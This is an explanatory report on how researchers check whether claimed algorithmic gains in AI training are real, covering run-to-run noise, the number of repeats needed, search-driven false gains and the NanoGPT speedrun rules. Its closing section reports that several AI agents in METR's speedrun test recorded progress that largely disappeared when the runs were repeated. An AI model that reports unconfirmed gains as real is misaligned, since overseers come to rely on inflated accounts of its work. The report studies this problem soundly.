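# Checking Whether an AI Research Improvement Is Real, and Whether That Check Limits Automated Research

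## What counts as a real improvement in AI research

AI developers spend much of their time trying new ways to build models, such as a different network design, a different rule for adjusting the network as it learns, another training recipe, or a new technique for shaping the model after its main training. Such a change is an algorithmic improvement if it produces a better model with the same computing power ("compute"), or an equally good model with less.

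In 2025 and 2026, AI agents (language models that can write and run code over many steps) took on a growing part of AI research. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes, codes, runs and interprets AI experiments with little or no human help. Automated researchers report gains quickly and in large numbers, but many of those gains disappear when someone repeats the experiment more carefully. Confirmation means establishing that a claimed improvement is real and holds where a developer would use it. Researchers disagree about how much compute and human judgment confirmation needs.

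### Training runs, loss and seeds

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion. A training run sets these values by feeding the model text in batches. For each batch, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

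Researchers measure the compute of a run in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) or in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports that the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours and that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 30.84 million, on more powerful chips. These are full-scale runs, which train a model at the size the company releases. Researchers first test an idea with a proxy test, a small experiment that uses little compute and that they hope will predict the result of a large one.

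The usual score is validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probability p₁ to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N tokens

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 every time has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. At 1 in 8 the loss is 2.08. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss: 10 for one of these models and 8 for the other.

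Loss misses much of the improvement in AI models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a common measure for comparing companies' models, and published OpenAI's own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but noted that perplexity covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and that it varies with the data set and how a developer splits text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, the later phase in which developers train the model further on particular skills, such as step-by-step reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects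 that the graph's shape is partly an artifact of measurement. To judge a change to post-training, researchers mostly compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

A loss or a score means little until a researcher compares it with a baseline, the existing method trained on the same data with the same compute. Both runs also involve chance, because the program randomly chooses the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. A number called the seed determines those choices, and changing only the seed slightly changes the final loss. When one new run beats one baseline run, the difference may come from the method, from chance, or from some unknown mix of the two.

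### The size of a gain

It is hard to say whether a difference of 0.03 in loss is a lot, so researchers translate it into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute that the old method would need to reach some loss, divided by the compute that the new method needs to reach the same loss:

gain = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

If the old method takes 120 GPU-hours to reach a given loss and the new one takes 100, the gain is 1.2x. A gain of 1x means the new method needs as much compute as the old one, and a gain below 1x means it needs more.

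Researchers usually get the 120 by training the baseline at several sizes and reading the figure off the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline reaches a loss of 3.10 with 100 GPU-hours and 3.04 with 150, and that the new method reaches 3.07 with 100. Over so short a range, loss falls in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so the baseline would reach 3.07 about halfway between 100 and 150 on a log scale, at 122 GPU-hours. The gain is about 1.2x. Small changes in loss change this estimate a lot. If the new method's loss had been 0.015 higher, the same calculation would have given 1.1x, and if it had been 0.015 lower, nearly 1.4x.

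Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the same quantity a "compute multiplier". In his example, a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of training a model that scores 40% on a coding test from $10 million to $5 million. He wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly discovers many such gains, frequently small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x), and occasionally very large ones (about 10x). He published no data for these figures, so they are an insider's summary.

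Small gains matter because they multiply. Amodei guessed in the same essay that progress in methods was cutting the compute needed for a given capability about fourfold a year. Eight gains of 1.2x multiply to 4.3x if they combine fully. If four of the eight aren't real, the product is 2.1x, and a company that planned its next model around 4.3x will get about half the gain it expected. It is also much easier to mistake noise for a gain of 1.2x than for one of 10x, as the wobble in the invented example suggests.

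The gain from a change is often scale-dependent, meaning that it varies with the size of the run, so a single figure can't describe it at every size. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses a comparison between the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the older LSTM. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher who tests changes only on a small model may discard a very valuable one or keep one that helps only small models.

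### The research loop

A researcher, human or automated, thinks of a change, such as a new schedule for how strongly training adjusts the model's parameters as the run goes on. The researcher writes the code, runs an experiment on a small model and compares the result with the baseline, then drops the idea, varies it and tests it again, or takes it further. If the idea holds up, the laboratory adopts it, meaning that engineers build it into the recipe for the next full-scale run.

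Confirmation comes between the first encouraging comparison and adoption, and it repeats the experiment and comparison under harder conditions. After the search that found the chosen variant has ended, the researcher runs the variant again with new seeds, a step called revalidation. She also tunes the baseline as carefully as the new method, tries other data or benchmarks, moves up to a larger model, and checks the code and logs for mistakes. These checks take compute and attention that could have gone to the next idea.

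OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes the loop inside a laboratory in much the same way. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. The company also sorts its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. Between January and August 2026, its researchers increased their use of agents in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text agents produced.

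In its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code to serve models to users. Monitoring a run successfully does not show that an agent can judge whether the run's result is real. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which covers the same figures, notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Meanwhile, the number of results to check is growing. OpenAI recorded more experiments per experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though its compute had also grown.

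A claimed gain can turn out false in five ways. The new method may have scored higher because of a lucky random seed. Researchers may have tried fifty variants and reported the best, so part of its lead is luck. The comparison may rely on an untuned baseline or a single benchmark that happens to suit the change. The gain may be real in a small model but shrink, or become a loss, in a large one. Or the report may be misleading because of a bug, test data that leaked into training, or claims that the runs don't support.

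Outsiders often lack the material to tell which of these has happened. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed the public record of 24 working automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The dispute over confirmation

Some researchers think that confirming improvements will limit the speed of automated research, because it requires either large runs or expert judgment, and adding more agents provides neither. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language-model methods and concluded that the largest advances, especially the Transformer, gave little or no benefit at small scale, so developers needed a great deal of compute to discover and validate them. People who train large models also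 report the opposite problem. The Epoch AI post includes a remark from Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The argument about judgment comes largely from people who have worked alongside agents. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes eleven experiments in which an agent tried to improve published algorithms in different fields. The agent usually needed no hint about which technical direction to take, but the results became more defensible where the human switched the data set, asked whether the agent was beating the right baseline, or noticed that it had misidentified files. The paper concludes that the hard part has moved from writing code to deciding what to improve and verifying that the gain is "real, general, and novel". According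 to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), the AI researcher Jerry Tworek has similarly argued that as agents get better at producing research, the bottleneck moves from generation to verification. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave agents open-ended projects, where no score settles whether the work is good, and experts rejected what the agents wrote.

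People who doubt the cap think small tests and better judgment are enough. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, argues in reply to Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that progress in algorithms has not slowed, even though compute growth has left fewer frontier-sized runs worldwide. Josephson partly agrees, answering that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end processors, and that medium-sized tests like these probably give enough signal, with some help from theory and researchers' taste. That leaves few people claiming that every idea needs a full-scale run. The remaining disagreement is about how much smaller than full scale a test can be before it misleads, which experiments can measure.

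Optimists expect AI systems to acquire judgment. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was very confident about tasks whose results can be verified and had a little doubt about those that are hard to verify, such as fundamental discoveries. He added that skill was already carrying over from the first kind to the second. OpenAI staff say they are still better than the models at choosing which ideas to test. One of them, a pretraining specialist quoted by the Russian outlet iXBT in *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026), was not at all sure that this would last.

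METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took the closest outside look at a laboratory so far when it examined internal data at Anthropic in 2026. Its findings lean towards the optimists. According to its report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no evidence that limits on experiment compute, or on anything else it considered, would significantly hold back further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident, because its picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

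Better checking may not lead to better discoveries. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the strength of the check, keeping the source of ideas fixed and setting the criteria in advance. Stronger checks did not produce better discoveries in either of the two domains. A later analysis tentatively suggested that the mix of proposals mattered instead. If few of the ideas tried are real improvements (a low base rate), even a perfect check will reject most of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes verifying results from choosing directions, and argues that the two problems only partly overlap. For example, a check can establish that a new training rule saves a fifth of the compute, but not whether training rules were worth working on.

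Forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. If each improvement needs its own large test, a laboratory that can run fifty such tests a year will confirm at most fifty improvements a year, however many ideas its agents propose. If small tests and the agents' own judgment are enough, the number of confirmed improvements can rise with the number and skill of the agents, and AI progress could speed up a great deal without a matching increase in chips.

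## Random variation between training runs and the number of repeats a small gain needs

Changing only the random seed slightly changes a run's final loss, so a new method that is exactly as good as the old one will have the lower loss in about half of all single comparisons. The larger this variation is relative to the gain the researcher is looking for, the more it matters and the more times she has to repeat the experiment.

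### Where the variation comes from

The seed controls the initial weights (the parameters' starting values), the order of the data, and any randomness that the method itself adds, such as dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Two runs with the same seed should in principle be identical, but they often differ because graphics processors split a long sum into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. The computer rounds every intermediate result, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences grow over thousands of steps.

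The choice of data and settings adds variation too. Researchers split their data into training and test sets, and a different split would give a different score. They also search for good hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). Repeating that search would probably give slightly different hyperparameters.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources one at a time. They used five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks with the BERT model, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds and held every other source fixed. They also did 200 runs with all seeds fixed to measure the numerical noise, and repeated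 the hyperparameter search 20 times for each of several search methods. The choice of data caused the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and data order and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as initial weights.

The combined variation was about as large as the typical gap between successive published records on the same tasks, so some of those records may have been due to luck. Bouthillier and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including one by Henderson and colleagues from 2018, in which loose choices of hyperparameters led to results that others could not reproduce. However, none of the five tasks involved training a language model from scratch, and the models were small by today's standards.

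The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record attempt by three Yale students, who ran the previous record's code ten times on a machine with eight H200 processors. The loss averaged 3.27941 with a standard deviation of 0.00145 (0.04%), and the time averaged 80.40 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.105 seconds (0.13%). This variation is small, but the gains that contestants look for are small as well.

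The spread may also depend on the method. When the students lengthened the text passages in stages during training, the standard deviation of the loss rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023. They suspected that the abrupt changes in length had destabilized the end of the run, or that they had done too few runs to estimate the spread well. If the larger spread is real, a researcher who assumed this variant was as steady as the baseline would do too few repeats.

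Benchmark scores are noisier. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of about

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they observed on their three classification tasks. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard deviation of the score is 9 percentage points on a 30-question exam and 2.2 points on a 500-question one. Averaging over runs with different seeds reduces the variation from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation from which questions are on the exam. Scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks, which are often used to evaluate reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), are also highly sensitive to the random seed, prompt format, text generation settings, and even hardware and software. Reported gains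 on these benchmarks have often depended on unclear comparisons or unreported variation.

### How many repeats a gain needs

Suppose that runs of each method vary with standard deviation s, and that the researcher runs each method n times and compares the averages. An average over n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of

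SE = s × √(2/n)

If the two methods are equally good, the measured difference will fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of comparisons. A researcher who accepts only differences larger than that, in either direction, will wrongly find a difference between equal methods 5% of the time. This is called a 5% two-sided significance level.

She also wants a good chance of noticing a gain that is real. If the true gain d were exactly 1.96 SE, the measured difference would fall short of her threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of passing it (80% power), d has to be larger by another 0.84 SE. That gives

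d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

A gain as large as the noise requires 16 runs of each method. A gain half as large requires about 63, and one a third as large requires about 141. The formula assumes that the noise s is already known. Estimating it from the same runs requires slightly more runs, 17 instead of 16 in the first case.

The speedrun figures show what this means for a 1% gain. The students cut the old record's run from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410 without changing anything else. This saved 1.64 seconds, or 2% of the time, and raised the loss by 0.00375. So a 1% saving in training time is worth about 0.0018 in loss, only a little more than the noise of 0.0014. With these numbers, the formula gives the following:

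| Runs of each method | Smallest gain found 80% of the time, relative to the noise | The same gain as a saving in speedrun time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × s | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.3 × s | 1.7% |
| 8 | 1.4 × s | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1.0 × s | 0.75% |
| 63 | 0.5 × s | 0.4% |
| 141 | 0.33 × s | 0.25% |

A 1% gain takes about ten runs of each method to detect. Djdumpling considered eight runs enough to detect an effect as large as the noise, but by this calculation eight runs would detect it only about half the time. A 1.2x gain would lower the loss by about 0.03 if the same conversion from gain to loss held. That is more than 20 times the noise, so one run of each method would be enough to detect it. For pretraining at this size, random variation is mainly a problem for gains of a few percent or less. It is a much bigger problem on benchmarks. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 51% correct would take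 about 39,000 questions per model if each model got its own set of questions.

Many researchers accept a new method if it wins by about as much as earlier published improvements did, without calculating a threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this habit using the spreads they had measured. With one run per method, the simulated researcher accepted about 10% of false gains and missed about 75% of the real ones that were large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut the share of false gains accepted to below 5%, but raised the share of real ones missed to about 90%. The threshold stayed at about two standard deviations of a single run however many runs were averaged, whereas 1.96 SE shrinks as n grows. Their own rule accepts a gain only if the share of repeated runs in which the new method beats the old one is reliably above half and could plausibly be 75%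 or more. It accepted about 5% of false gains and missed about 30% of real ones.

Repeats are also worth less if they leave some source of variation fixed. Suppose a researcher tunes the hyperparameters once and then does k runs with new seeds. Those runs share whatever luck there was in the tuning, so their results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

s²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × s²

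With ρ at 0.1, the variance never falls much below 0.1 × s², the value ten independent runs would give, even with a thousand runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating a run with only new initial weights, the usual practice at the time, was equivalent to at most about two fully independent repeats, even on the task where it worked best. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. A hundred repeats done this way took 21 hours of compute, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was redone each time. They advised varying as much as possible, since it takes no extra compute.

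A company usually trains its largest model once. With one run of each method, a gain has to be about four times the noise before a researcher can expect to detect it, and she can't measure the noise from a single run. She would have to estimate it from smaller models and hope that the estimate still applies. Repeating the run isn't feasible, since 16 runs of each of two methods at the size of DeepSeek-V3's final run would take 89 million GPU-hours. For the speedrun, 32 runs take about 6 GPU-hours.

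METR makes the same distinction in its 2026 work on the speedrun. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it can see how a pretraining method performs on a frontier model, whereas improvements in post-training or in running finished models are often cheap to check. To check small pretraining gains, companies have little choice but to do the repeats on small models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun as a working protocol

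Since its launch in May 2024, the speedrun has been a public test of dozens of claimed small gains. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of the ideas have spread to much larger models. For example, the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with the Muon optimizer, a rule for updating parameters that came out of the contest.

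Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the contest's rules as they stood in May 2025. Contestants may change almost anything about the method, but not the stream of training or validation text, and they may not turn on extra compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require very long preparation. The average validation loss must be 3.28 or lower. Because runs vary, contestants must submit enough run logs to show this at p < 0.01, meaning that if the true average were 3.28, results this good would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. Contestants who only make the same calculations run faster don't have to pass this significance test. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the rules from February 2025, has no such exemption.

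The Yale entry shows how the loss test works. The students added a small learnable correction to the model's attention layers, which let them cut 30 steps and still reach the target. Over ten runs, the loss averaged 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The test divides the distance from the limit by the standard error:

t = (3.28 − 3.27865) / (0.00105 / √10) ≈ 4.1

With ten runs, t has to be above about 2.8, so the entry passed easily. The old record's code would have failed on the same machine, where its average loss of 3.27941 gives a t of 1.3. Entries tend to finish close to the loss limit because contestants use any spare margin to train for fewer steps.

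Djdumpling describes the p-value of about 0.0014 as evidence that the new loss is better than the old record's, but that value matches the test of the new loss against the 3.28 limit. The two average losses differ by only 0.00076, which gives a t of about 1.3, and the students would have needed about 44 runs of each method to detect a difference that small reliably. Their record is for time and still holds, because the new version was 0.55 seconds faster, several times the noise in the timings. The best evidence that the correction does something is their control run of the old code with the same 30 steps removed, in which the loss rose to 3.28316, over the limit.

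The contest rules don't require that control, and without it the loss test can't distinguish a better method from a shorter run. On the students' machine, each step lowered the loss by about 0.000125, and the old record's average loss was about 0.0006 below the 3.28 limit. Someone could remove three or four steps, change nothing else, and still have an average loss below 3.28, so they could pass the test with enough runs. The run would be only about a quarter of a percent faster, but some records are nearly that small. METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, and the speed-ups ranged from 0.3% to 3.1%.

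OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best small model in under ten minutes, avoids this problem by testing the improvement itself. Its rules, as reproduced in Mintlify's *record submissions*, require a contestant to show at p < 0.01 that an entry beats the current record by at least 0.005 in loss. An entry whose true gain is exactly 0.005 will therefore almost always fail. Under the same rules, contestants who try many seeds and keep a lucky one may face disqualification. The speedrun's optimizer track, in which contestants may change the optimizer and a few related settings but not the model, similarly requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Prime Intellect's agents backed their candidate records with 8 or 31 runs.

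Time is harder to compare than loss because it depends on the machine. The Yale students measured the old record's code at 80.4 seconds on their own machine and 85.9 seconds on rented H100s, while the official time was about 81.8 seconds. These gaps are several times larger than the gain they were claiming. The contest therefore requires contestants to rerun the old record's code on the same machine as their new code, and the maintainer subtracts only the difference from the official time.

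METR gives an example. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contributor could only reproduce it at 86.74. With the new changes, the run took 86.22 seconds. The gain is

86.74 − 86.22 = 0.52 seconds

and the new official time is 86.10 − 0.52 = 85.58 seconds. A contributor who had compared the new time directly with the official record would have concluded that the changes made training slower.

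Changes to software and rules also affect the times. Record 21 originally took 2.933 minutes. In February 2025 the organizers changed the rules on timing and compiler settings and reran it in 2.997 minutes. In May they reran it with the latest version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, and it took 3.014 minutes. Record 22 then took 2.990 minutes, which was slower than record 21's original time but faster than its latest one. The change of PyTorch version had added about a second, more than the 0.66 seconds that record 23 saved the next day.

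Researchers who study AI agents have adopted the same practice. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the speedrun's records, and reran every human record on their own machines before comparing. They used three seeds for each combination of record, model, search method and hints, which took 6,840 agent runs. Using 16 seeds would have taken more than 36,000. Three seeds can reliably show only differences of at least 2.3 times the noise in any one combination, so the averages over all 19 records are much more trustworthy than the result for a single record.

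### Paired seeds and sequential tests

A researcher can often reduce the number of repeats by making the two methods share their luck. In a paired design, she runs the old and new methods with the same seed and the same data order, takes the difference, and then does the same with another seed. If the two results in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs she needs is

n ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (s/d)²

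For a gain as large as the noise, a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs cuts the number of pairs needed from 16 to 8, while a correlation of zero doesn't reduce it. A researcher can still follow the advice to vary everything by changing the seed, the data order and other sources of variation from one pair to the next, while keeping them the same within each pair.

For language-model training the saving may be modest. Two runs that start out identical can drift apart after a small change to the method, just as they do after a rounding difference, and they may share less of their random variation as training goes on. A researcher can check this by estimating the correlation from her first few pairs. For a different reason, the Yale students built every change so that the model's first output was numerically identical to the old model's, usually by starting a new parameter at zero. Bugs in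 several of their earlier variants had made it hard to tell whether a difference at the start meant anything, and an exact match at step 0 ruled those bugs out.

Pairing works much better on benchmarks, where both models can answer the same questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. If these make up 10% of the questions, a researcher needs about 7,850 questions to detect an improvement of one percentage point, compared with 39,000 for each model without pairing.

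She can also save runs by checking results as they come in. The simplest way is to screen the ideas first. The Yale students ran each idea once, dropped about a third, and ran the rest eight times. One dropped idea had raised the loss by 0.04, nearly 30 times the noise, so it needed no more runs. Screening is safe as long as it removes only clear failures. If the students had dropped every idea that came out slightly behind after one run, they would have lost many small real gains.

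Repeated testing, however, raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first success, will accept a useless change about 14% of the time. To get back to 5%, she has to use a stricter threshold for every test, about p < 0.016 in this case. The speedrun's published rules call for "enough run logs" but don't fix the number in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.01 therefore has more than a 1% chance of passing with a method that doesn't quite reach the target.

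Abraham Wald, a statistician, worked out an efficient version of this approach in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After each pair of runs, the researcher calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if the gain were d than if there were no gain. With independent seeds, a pair in which the new method wins by x adds

d × (x − d/2) / (2s²)

to the logarithm of that ratio. To match the error rates used above, she accepts the gain when the ratio reaches 32, drops the idea when it falls to about 0.2, and otherwise runs another pair. If the gain is real and as large as the noise, she will need about 10 pairs on average, and if there is no gain, about 6, compared with 16 for the fixed design. The true averages are slightly higher, because she can only stop after a complete pair. The saving is largest for ideas that don't work, and in most research those are the majority.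 One of the speedrun contributors that METR interviewed spent about three days testing a bank of around 30 ideas, and only one of them worked.

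## How searching through many variants produces false gains

The arithmetic of repeats applies when a researcher chooses one change before testing it. Researchers usually try many changes and keep the one that scored best, and an automated researcher may try several hundred in a couple of days. The change with the best score tends to look better than it is, even if every experiment was sound, because luck helps determine which change scores best.

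### The best of many useless variants

Suppose a researcher runs many variants of a method once each, and every variant is exactly as good as the baseline. Their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of s. Each variant will match the baseline on average, but the best of 10 will beat it by about 1.5s, the best of 100 by about 2.5s, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2s. In the Yale students' speedrun measurements, s was about 0.8% of training time, so the best of 100 useless variants would seem to save about 2%. The six speedrun records that METR discussed with contributors saved 1.6% on average.

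Repeating the runs shrinks this false lead but doesn't remove it. If the researcher runs each of the 100 variants eight times and compares averages, the best variant will still seem to save about 0.7%.

These figures assume that the variants' scores are independent. Real variants are often small edits of the same program, tested on the same data, so they share some of their luck. If every pair of variants' scores has a correlation of ρ, the best one's lead over the average variant is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the best of 100 leads by 1.8s instead of 2.5s. But luck in the baseline's score affects every comparison. If she ran the baseline only once, with a bad seed, most of the 100 variants will seem to beat it.

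In a real search, some variants are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of t, then the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real is, on average,

t² / (t² + s²)

Half of the winner's lead is real if the variants differ in quality as much as the noise, and a tenth is real if they differ a third as much. Hu and Tang tested the formula behind these figures by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, then scoring every rewrite on 600 questions that the search never used. The formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.06. When the search scored rewrites on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the task and model.

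### How many successes are real

A significance test limits how often a useless idea passes, but the researcher wants to know how many of the ideas that passed are useful. That depends on the base rate. Suppose that 1 idea in 20 is a real improvement, that her test detects 80% of real improvements, and that it wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas. If she tests 1,000 ideas, 50 are real and 40 of those pass. Of the 950 useless ones, about 48 pass. So only 46% of her successes are real. In general, with a base rate of b, power of w and a false-positive rate of a, the share is

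b × w / (b × w + (1 − b) × a)

The two-sided 5% test from the previous section raises the share to 63%, because half of its false positives look like losses, so only 2.5% of useless ideas pass as gains.

An independent second test helps much more than a slightly stricter first one. If she tests the 88 successes again with fresh runs, about 32 of the 40 real ones pass and only 2 or 3 of the useless ones do, so 93% of the remaining successes are real. The second round adds less than 9% to the number of tests. She loses another 8 real improvements, leaving 32 of the original 50. If both rounds compare the ideas with the same unlucky baseline run, the tests aren't independent, and ideas that passed the first round because of that run will pass the second too.

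When a smaller share of the ideas tried work, a larger share of the apparent successes are false. The speedrun contributor found one working idea among about 30. At that rate, about 36% of the ideas that pass the same test would be real improvements. If 1 in 100 ideas work, the share is 14% for ideas that pass one test and 72% for those that pass two.

The base rate probably also falls during a search, as the easy improvements run out. *Rehearse* (2026) reports such a decline in the logs of AutoSOTA, a system in which agents repeatedly modify AI methods to raise a score. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agents' changes improved the score, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% did, by an average of 0.3%. A change that did nothing would raise a noisy score about half the time, so many of the late successes may be luck.

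### Loops that keep any change with a better score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simple automated researcher called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how a coding agent edits a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. Each experiment runs for a fixed time and produces one score, the model's error on validation text. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved, undoes it if not, and then tries something else. Over two days, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. The same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on his company's data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

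Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments that he had missed in months of tuning by hand, and he concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective metric exists.

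The loop is weak because it has no estimate of the noise in that metric. If all the changes were useless, the first would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, the third a 1 in 4 chance of beating all three, and so on. Over 700 experiments these chances add up to about 6, so a loop that compares each score with the best so far would keep about six useless changes. Dean Sharon reports about the same number in *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*. After 700 experiments he had six "improvements" and no confidence in any of them. He then wrote a tool that estimates the noise before deciding which changes matter.

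Karpathy's 20 changes are too many for luck alone, which would rarely produce more than about 11. The speed-up on the larger model is also some evidence that the changes work, because the search had not used that model. But that test combined all 20 changes, so some of them may do nothing. Kahn doesn't mention anyone else reproducing Karpathy's result, and outsiders can't reproduce Lütke's because he used internal data.

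A loop like this can also make a system worse while its score rises. Hu and Tang work out an example in which a change is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise. The loop rejects the change most of the time, but when it accepts it, the change appears on average about half a standard deviation better. In their experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, so the loop had many chances to accept a bad one.

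One study, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance, tested loops that proposed four rewrites per round and accepted the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its true accuracy. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the measured gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

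The same thing happened with GEPA, a widely used program that improves instructions in this way. Starting from a good program and scoring on 16 questions, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These experiments changed instructions rather than training methods, and 16 questions is a very small test. Researchers who change training methods usually have more test data, but they face the same problem if the gains they look for are small enough.

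### METR's agents on the speedrun

In July 2026, METR measured how much of a search's reported gain remains on retesting. It gave six AI models one long run each on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds to train. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model use and computing over five days, and had 32 H100 processors, enough for four speedruns at once. METR told the agents to explore with a few runs per idea and to confirm promising ideas with eight. It then reran every solution that had claimed progress, along with the three best for each $500 spent, more than 40 times each.

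All six models made progress according to the agents' own records. METR reran the solutions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found them no faster than the starting code. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR says is equivalent to one or two human contributions.

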